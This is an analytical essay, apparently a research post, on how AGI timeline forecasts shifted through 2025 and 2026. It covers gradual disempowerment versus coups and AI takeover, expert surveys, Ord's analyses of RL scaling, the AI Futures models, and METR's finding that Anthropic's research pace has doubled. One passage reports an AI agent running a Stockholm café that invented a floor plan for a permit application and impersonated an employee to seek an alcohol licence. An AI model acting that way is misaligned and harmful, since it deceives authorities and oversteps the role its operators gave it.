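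The sceptics' first objection is that human shareholders would keep the profits of AI-run companies. They think it matters little whether the owners can follow what the AI systems do, since shareholders today rarely know what their companies are doing and still collect most of the profit. One sceptic asked how the owners would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for its AI gods. He wanted a simple story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and no human held power at the end, but he couldn't construct one himself.

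The economist Tyler Cowen made a related objection, that humans would own the AI systems and so control them. Mowshowitz replied that many owners would deliberately let their AI act on its own, because an AI that has to wait for human approval loses to one that doesn't. That explains how owners could lose control of daily decisions, but not quite how they would lose the profits, unless AI systems can own property or somebody stops paying. Duvenaud expected the law to change eventually, because he thought it unstable for the most productive and persuasive beings in a society to remain without legal rights forever. Another defender of the paper likewise guessed that the denial of rights to AI would be the first safeguard to go.

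Defenders also pointed to the British monarchy. In the Middle Ages, the king had a large say in the customs duties his officials collected and could spend the money. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has practically no control over it. A critic answered that kings were forced into this position. Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and the American colonies fought a war over taxes. Later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to earlier ones. I think the critic's argument is stronger, because such a bloody history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss of influence. The example does support the weaker claim that someone can keep a title and a palace long after losing any real power.

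Another of Duvenaud's examples also points towards power concentration. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he noted that ordinary people who expected AI to be the next big thing had no direct way to buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, although big investors could. He offered this as a case of institutions shutting people out without anyone intending it. But it shuts out most people while making a few much richer, as the sceptics predict.

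Timelines matter here because a coup needs far less time than the erosion of a whole society's influence. Duvenaud observed that if somebody announces on the radio today that he is the new president, officials can call soldiers they know to find out whether it's true, but they would have nobody to call if a few people held the administrator passwords to a robot army. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected the danger of coups to come before that of AI takeover.

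A fast takeoff therefore shifts attention from gradual disempowerment to coups for the same reason it shifts attention to AI takeover. In the invented example, with a 5% yearly risk of AI takeover, there is a 46% chance that 15 years of erosion will finish before a takeover happens. If there is also a separate 5% yearly risk of a coup by humans, the chance that erosion will finish before either event is 21%.

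Some people did not choose between these dangers. One participant in the LessWrong discussion put the combined chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy at around 40%, and the chance of direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10% once companies had taken precautions. By this estimate, the dangers that takeover research leaves out are about four times as likely as takeover itself. But the 40% includes both a slow process that nobody intends and a planned grab for power, which need different remedies.

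### What researchers said in surveys

If expecting AGI soon leads people towards structural threat models, researchers with short timelines should rank structural dangers higher than researchers with longer timelines do. Testing this requires survey data on both timelines and threat rankings from the same people, and very few surveys collect both.

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), 75 of the 135 researchers approached divided their probability among five ways an existential catastrophe might happen, plus "other". The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were closer to the 2025 dispute. Interviewees most often described takeover by unaligned AI, but some already mentioned extreme inequality, collapsing institutions and "gradual human disempowerment". Safety researchers were therefore using that phrase months before OpenAI's reasoning models and well before the paper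 that made it famous.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in February 2025, reports a survey of 111 AI experts. About 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. Responses to the first statement were closely tied to respondents' other opinions. Safety researchers gave it an average of 1.86 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, while the other groups averaged about 3. Expecting AGI sooner does seem to go with more concern in general, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it goes with concern about institutions in particular.

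Structural dangers rank fairly high in surveys of wider groups, though the questions were not about AGI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and centralisation of power came second, with 23.5%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top two were chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. The five-year limit also excludes dangers that people expect to unfold slowly.

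RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, which didn't make the top ten concerns. They were thinking mostly of more immediate social problems. Most of them had probably never been worried about takeover, so they shouldn't be counted as having shifted their concern from takeover to structural risk.

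The closest thing to a direct test was a survey in February 2026, before a small, invitation-only summit for leaders in work on existential risk. The organisers asked participants when they expected AGI and which problems should get more or fewer resources, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

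Respondents scored each area from −2 (much less work) to +2 (much more). Takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, got the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, but the organisers found that answers differed by timeline. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and almost all the opposition came from those who expected AGI later.

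That is close to the reverse of what the claim predicts. In this group, people with shorter timelines were keener on work against AI takeover, consistent with Hobbhahn's reasoning. They also tended to give a higher probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates. The area that gained the most support was planned seizure of power by humans, which isn't strictly a structural danger.

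The survey is weak evidence. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, and that several widely read memos for the event had urged more attention to takeovers by humans. An organiser thought that many participants had probably answered before they read the memos. The question was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted every area to grow, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to give something a low score. Misaligned AI already had the most people working on it, so a low score for it could mean that a respondent thought the danger was small, or only that enough people were already working on it.

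## August 2025 to January 2026: forecasts lengthen

While researchers argued over what short timelines implied, the timelines were getting longer. At the start of 2025, the forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031. A year later they expected it in November 2033, as Wiblin reported in January 2026. The two main forecasters at the AI Futures Project also moved their medians later:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
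|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

(AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.)

Wiblin thought forecasts had ended up later than they were before OpenAI released its reasoning models. That is true of Kokotajlo's forecast, but Lifland's median only returned to its mid-2024 level.

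### Reasoning didn't spread

During 2025 it became clear that models' gains in reasoning mostly weren't carrying over to tasks that can't be checked automatically. The models improved a lot at mathematics, logic and programming, but they didn't suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. The senior employee who had thought such carryover could lead to very fast progress told Wiblin that this possibility was basically ruled out, and he expected AGI later as a result.

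By January 2026, many people thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its coding tools were changing this. Wiblin answered that if these models could work on their own, it was because Anthropic had trained them on that kind of work. Progress can continue that way, but companies have to pay for each skill separately.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a reason in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). (RL is reinforcement learning.) A model that learns by predicting text gets feedback on every token, which is a word or part of a word. Ord estimated that each token teaches it at most about 3 bits of information for most of its training. In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail problems, the model gets feedback only once per attempt. If its chance of success is p, the result carries

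−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

The information peaks at 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to about 0.47 bits when p is 90%. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, and Ord guessed that one of METR's longer tasks takes about a million. He concluded that the new method gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information for the same amount of computation.

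Ord guessed that such training makes a model very good at the tasks it practises but adds little breadth. Google DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems had the same weakness. One was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

He cautioned that the real disadvantage could be far smaller than a million to one. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a lot of text on the internet isn't worth learning, whereas knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always useful. Trainers can also reward partial success.

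### Longer thinking and more training

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated the effect of better reasoning from that of longer thinking by comparing Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he assumed it was built from. ("Inference" is running a model, as opposed to training it.) For each test, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the length of its answers and read off how well it would have done with answers as short as the older model's. He attributed any improvement over the older model at that length to training, and the rest to longer thinking.

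| Test | Gain from training (percentage points) | Gain from longer thinking (percentage points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two analysts at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had used the same data to suggest that the gain came about equally from training and from longer output. They had compared the models with the reasoning model's thinking turned off, but its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's, so they attributed to training some of the gain that came from length. Ord's correction seems right, though it covers only one pair of models from one company.

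This matters for forecasts because a company can go from no thinking time to a minute of it only once. Wiblin said the world didn't have enough chips to go on to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions.

Companies could instead do more of the training. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated the effect using two graphs OpenAI had published with o1, each covering a hundredfold increase in computation. A hundred times as much thinking raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for training is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 (100 × 100) times as much. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's graph for o3, where a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from 26% to 88%.

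Ord then compared this with the older method of training on more text. Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much training computation as the last. Other researchers had estimated that a hundredfold increase in this computation improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in the computation it uses to think. By Ord's rule, reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase in computation to produce the same improvement.

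Companies had managed the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost none. Ord illustrated this by supposing that it might have added 1% to the cost of o1 and 10% to the cost of o3. But in July 2025, a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for all the training before it. From there, ten times as much reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. A millionfold increase would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres. In a summary of the essay, Ord wrote that this "lengthens timelines".

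The 10,000-fold figure is less certain than the split between training and thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's graphs had few data points and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. In another study, changing the training method more than doubled the slope, although at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to make this training efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

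### Were agents getting too expensive?

In December, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* asked whether METR's time horizons were growing only because companies spent more on each task. Using a METR graph, he estimated that o3 cost about $350 per hour of human work at the limit of its ability, compared with $120 for a human engineer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. If that pattern continued, AI would be able to do a week's work some time before anyone could afford to use it. Ord called his evidence moderate and suspected that the OpenAI figures were several times too high because METR had estimated them from o1's prices.

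In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt disputed this view in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He argued that a bigger task naturally takes more computation, just as it takes a person more hours, so costs are a problem only if they rise as a share of what a person would charge. He suspected that they mostly hadn't, but he illustrated the point with invented data.

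Another 2026 analysis, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, checked this against METR's records. In successful attempts at tasks close to each model's time horizon, recent models cost about 3% as much as a person, and that share hadn't risen as models improved. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, time horizons since 2024 still doubled about every three months, almost the same rate as with no cost limit.

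The analysis also explains Ord's much higher figures. He had divided the spending limit a model needed to reach its full time horizon by that horizon. But a model's horizon partly reflects occasional successes on much longer tasks, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. For GPT-5, this amounts to dividing the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. The median cost of GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29.

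The 3% figure could be too low, because models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, but this bias would not easily hide a rising trend. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The Price of Progress* that prices for a given level of ability were also falling fast. Epoch AI estimated the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

This doesn't contradict Ord's finding that the first reasoning models gained mostly from thinking longer. But a model that costs 3% as much as a person could think about 30 times as long before costing the same. The one-off gain that forecasters thought was nearly used up therefore had much further to go, at least if companies could get the chips. This analysis came too late to affect the 2025 forecasts.

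### Impressive, but not much use at work

Many people also lengthened their forecasts because AI had changed work so little. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. One likely reason is that AI doesn't learn on the job. A new employee gets much better in the first few months, while an AI system soon stops improving.

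Older doubts about automating AI research also got more attention. One was that research depends on much more than engineering. Another was that improvements get harder to find, so a company whose AI writes 95% of its code may need all that help just to keep up its old pace.

AI progress itself hadn't slowed. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom expected AI to improve very quickly, had forecast how it would do that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

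| Measure | Start of the year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

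(The revenue figure for the start of the year was out of date, and the true one was probably about $6.4 billion.)

The revenue result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI wasn't useful. Forecasters therefore mostly lengthened their timelines because they had come to think the sources of a good year were running out, not because the year had been bad. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes how much faster time horizons had grown in 2024 and 2025, but its best guess was likewise a slowdown in 2026–27.

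Wiblin gave this explanation but admitted he wasn't sure the reasoning was right. Each method AI companies have scaled up has eventually given smaller returns, and so far they have always found another. He also thought the years from 2028 to 2032 might be decisive. Until then, the industry can grow by taking chips, electricity and engineers from the rest of the economy. By 2032 it will already have much of the available supply, and the next model might cost $1 trillion to train. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could take much longer.

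### The December 2025 model

On 30 December Kokotajlo and Lifland set out their forecasts using a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Like the April model, it starts from METR's time horizons and estimates the horizon AI needs to take over all of a company's coding. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI that speeds up research, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

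The model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all the coding, becoming an "automated coder". In the second, it catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself, though progress may still stall until the company gets more computing power.

AI speeds up research in two ways. Better coding lets a company run experiments sooner, although it still needs computing power to run them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Multiplying the number of experiments by their value gives the research effort, E. If S is how efficient the company's AI software has become, then

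growth rate of S = E / S^β

where β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose β is 1 and AI doubles the research effort. Progress is twice as fast at first, but by the time the software is twice as efficient, it has fallen back to its old pace. The April model had implicitly assumed that progress would stay twice as fast forever.

With Lifland's middle estimates and accelerating time horizons, the April model's first method gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The December model gave December 2031. The group broke down the five years roughly as follows:

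| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can replace programmers | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |

Most of this delay came from fixing the model, and only about seven months came from time horizons growing more slowly than the April settings implied. The delay is therefore stronger evidence that the April date was badly founded than that AI was falling behind.

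The AI Futures Project's model still used the accelerating curve that titotal had attacked, and that curve still affected the forecasts. Replacing it with an ordinary exponential curve moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder five years later, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of recent models brought the date back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports a similar result from a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, and puts the almost complete automation of AI research in late 2032.

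The forecasters weighed the model's output against their own judgment. Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April and was glad he had. He gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one arriving only after 2085. Kokotajlo felt intuitively that an automated coder was at most five years away. He suspected that his intuition was wrong and mostly went with the model, but he also had private information that suggested an earlier date, and he expected his next revision to shorten his timelines.

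The December model also predicted a slower takeoff. In its middle case, improvements in research taste alone don't set off an intelligence explosion, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, though in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. A slower takeoff leaves more time for people to lose their influence gradually, so the forecast from the group best known for a takeover story had moved slightly towards the conditions in which structural harms matter most.

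### What the newspapers reported

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) reported that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

Almost every part of that is wrong. In AI 2027, people don't die until mid-2030, and only in one of the two endings. The Guardian and three other papers compared the authors' old most likely year with a new result from median settings. They also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site was using Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median AGI forecast moved by about two and a half years between April and January.

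The AI Futures Project wrote to the publications, and the only one that replied denied that its article contained errors. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently stated its old medians or its new most likely year, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings. Even close followers had been confused. One reader commented under the group's announcement that a move from 2027 to 2031 was so drastic that he or she now trusted the group less.

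### Did planning for life after AGI fall?

If short forecasts were what made people plan for life after AGI, some of that planning should have stopped when the forecasts lengthened. The main examples from this period are:

| Date | Work | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Economists' conference at Stanford | Yes, its organisers had a research agenda by late 2024 |
| October 2025 | MacAskill's essay for effective altruists | Partly, since it built on his March paper |
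| Autumn 2025 | Google DeepMind advertises its post-AGI research job again | Yes, since April |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind advertises a job on "positive" AGI futures | Partly, as an extension of the April job |
| December 2025 | San Diego workshop | Partly, as a sequel to the July workshop |
| January 2026 | 80,000 Hours moves its AGI date later and keeps its strategy | Yes, since March |

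All of this is work that people began or continued. It doesn't rule out a decline, because organisations rarely announce the projects they decide against. A proper test would count grants, jobs and papers month by month.

80,000 Hours is the most useful case because it changed its forecast but kept its strategy. Google DeepMind also kept hiring, which costs more than finishing a conference that speakers have already agreed to attend. Both examples count against the idea that the planning depended on AGI arriving by about 2027 or 2030, but not against the looser idea that it depended on AGI arriving fairly soon.

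AGI in the early 2030s would still be soon. Wiblin cited an article by Helen Toner about how short even "long" timelines had become. She noted that sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who used to put human-level AI decades away, now thought it was about ten years off. Wiblin himself thought that two years is nowhere near enough to prepare the world and that ten "isn't comfortable either".

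MacAskill thought that work on institutions achieves more when there is more time, so a modest delay in someone's forecast, such as from 2028 to 2032, might even have made them keener on planning. Continued planning work therefore doesn't clearly show that the forecasts weren't a cause of it.

Not everyone's forecast lengthened. The economists at Stanford had cited AI companies' expectations, and in January 2026 Amodei was still writing that powerful AI might be one or two years away. People who relied on his forecasts therefore had no reason to stop planning for it.

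In early 2025, AI was improving and forecasts were getting shorter, so either could have prompted the planning. In late 2025, AI kept improving and the planning continued, even though forecasts got longer. This fits the view that people were responding more to the AI they could see than to forecast dates. A small example is *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (Stiennon, 2026), which Nisan Stiennon, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote for a study of how societies might adapt to AI. He argued that the AI already in use in January 2026 was powerful enough to transform the economy and politics.

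But six months is too short to tell. Funders commit money a year or more ahead, and researchers finish papers they have started. Any cuts people decided on in November 2025 would have shown up in 2026, when forecasts were getting shorter again.

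## 2026: forecasts shorten again and calls to slow AI development grow

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Rob Wiblin admits in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he finished explaining why forecasts had lengthened just as they began to shorten again.

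### Agents that could finish the job

The agents that changed people's minds ran on Claude Opus 4.5. During December, tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave it to work on a substantial project unsupervised. Wiblin saw no progress on the obstacles that sceptics had named, such as AI's failure to learn on the job. He thought more training had made each step less likely to go wrong, which matters a lot over a long task. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

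On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's tasks would reach 24 hours by December. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was rough (the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours), but Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by March, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

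In April Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their median forecasts for an automated coder by about a year and a half. They explained in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than the 5.5 they had assumed. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That change alone removes about one and a half doublings, or six months.

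| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

(These are medians for an automated coder. Brendan Halstead is a colleague at the AI Futures Project.)

For the August forecasts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wanted something better than time horizons to extrapolate, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. They preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the part above 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is u today, an automated coder needs U, and the part above 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

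d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling every five months. That gives 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The forecast's weak point was its estimate of current uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 was a compromise between these figures. A third method, based on revenue, gave a similar date, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Lifland's 80% range still ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

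People further from the AI companies changed their minds less. In its spring survey of experts and superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Its scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts gave about a one-in-three chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture. The panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050, but that question was new, so there is no earlier answer to compare it with. The panel finished answering on 11 May, before most of the evidence that alarmed people later in the year.

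In July, Wiblin, who follows the subject closely, thought the year's news had brought AGI about one year closer, and that this shift was typical of the people he read. He could now imagine AI research being fully automated in 2027, which would have shocked him before.

### METR measures Anthropic's pace

The largest change came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

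Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Measure | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
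| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

Others who had looked at parts of this graph earlier in the year saw less evidence of acceleration. In the spring Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell. Claude Mythos Preview had jumped above the trend, but it was a single model, and an unusually large training run might explain it. By July Wiblin had data on one more model, and progress seemed to have returned to its old pace. That was a reasonable reading of the released models, but as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it fails once the graph includes the unreleased models Anthropic was using internally. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.) METR was also confident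 that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a report of doubled progress might appeal to investors. But METR took no payment for the work, and it told readers that they had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

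In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Why twice as fast is a lot

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling how fast researchers work.

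Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If the yearly growth rate doubles while computing power contributes the same amount as before, algorithms must supply the whole increase. They would have to improve three times as fast as before if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed two-thirds. Cotra settled on two to three times, to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

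Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments).

To double the pace of progress with the same experiments, labour has to become four times as productive, and to triple it, nine times. A company that progresses faster also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the total at tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

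Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't achieve the same thing, because they would get in each other's way.

Ryan Greenblatt estimated in late 2025 that engineers ten times as productive would speed up AI progress by only about 70%, which fits these numbers quite well. But he hadn't foreseen how soon it would happen. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times in 2026.

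### A superhuman researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned it into a forecast. They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple way to get there is to take the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate and credit AI with 80% of it:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

This put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August the group had judged that events overall were moving 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario.

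They then asked when AI would become a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
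| Extend the growing effect of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed the most. In August, his median for an automated coder, a lower bar than SAR, was January 2030.

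The February date is the least convincing. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 4% of the model's runs had AI speeding up progress this much by November. Discarding the rest makes the model match the present, but the remaining runs may match it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

The simpler methods are more persuasive, since most of them get to 2027 or 2028 without assuming that progress accelerates further. But they aren't independent, because nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves. If the true acceleration is the 1.4 times that METR found across all developers, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3 times, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier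 progress looks slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

### Reasons to expect it later

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He thought the new forecasts had moved in the right direction and that some people were now overreacting. He pointed out that when growth is exponential, a small error in estimating how fast it is accelerating greatly changes the predicted date. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if companies raced ahead and had nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

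Other doubts are about what the tests measure. METR's result covers tasks with clear answers, and most jobs are messier. Wiblin's best example is a Stockholm café where the company Andon Labs put an AI called Mona in charge. Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity. It also ordered 120 eggs that the café couldn't cook, invented a floor plan for a permit application, and impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so getting as far as serving coffee was a partial success.

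More controlled tests showed the same gap. By July, AI graders preferred a human professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time on short, well-defined office tasks. On a new test that simulates a month of office work, the same model fully completed only about 3% of tasks. Nobody could tell whether the gap was closing. If it isn't, companies may end up with AI that is superhuman at programming but can't run a research project.

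Limited computing power might also hold research back. Wiblin noted that Anthropic's research staff had grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up progress, and wondered whether replacing all of them with AI might only double the pace. METR's estimate has weakened this argument considerably, because the pace seems to have doubled while the humans were still there. METR still found that AI couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

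Revenue growth is harder to explain. In July Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. By November revenue growth was slowing, and in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano, an AI researcher, why this was happening if the pace of AI progress had doubled. Customers might be expected to notice the faster improvement and spend more.

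In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. That reason for scepticism no longer holds, because by November OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of new results in about a month. Mathematics has checkable answers, however, so these results are weak evidence about cafés.

### Post-AGI plans in 2026

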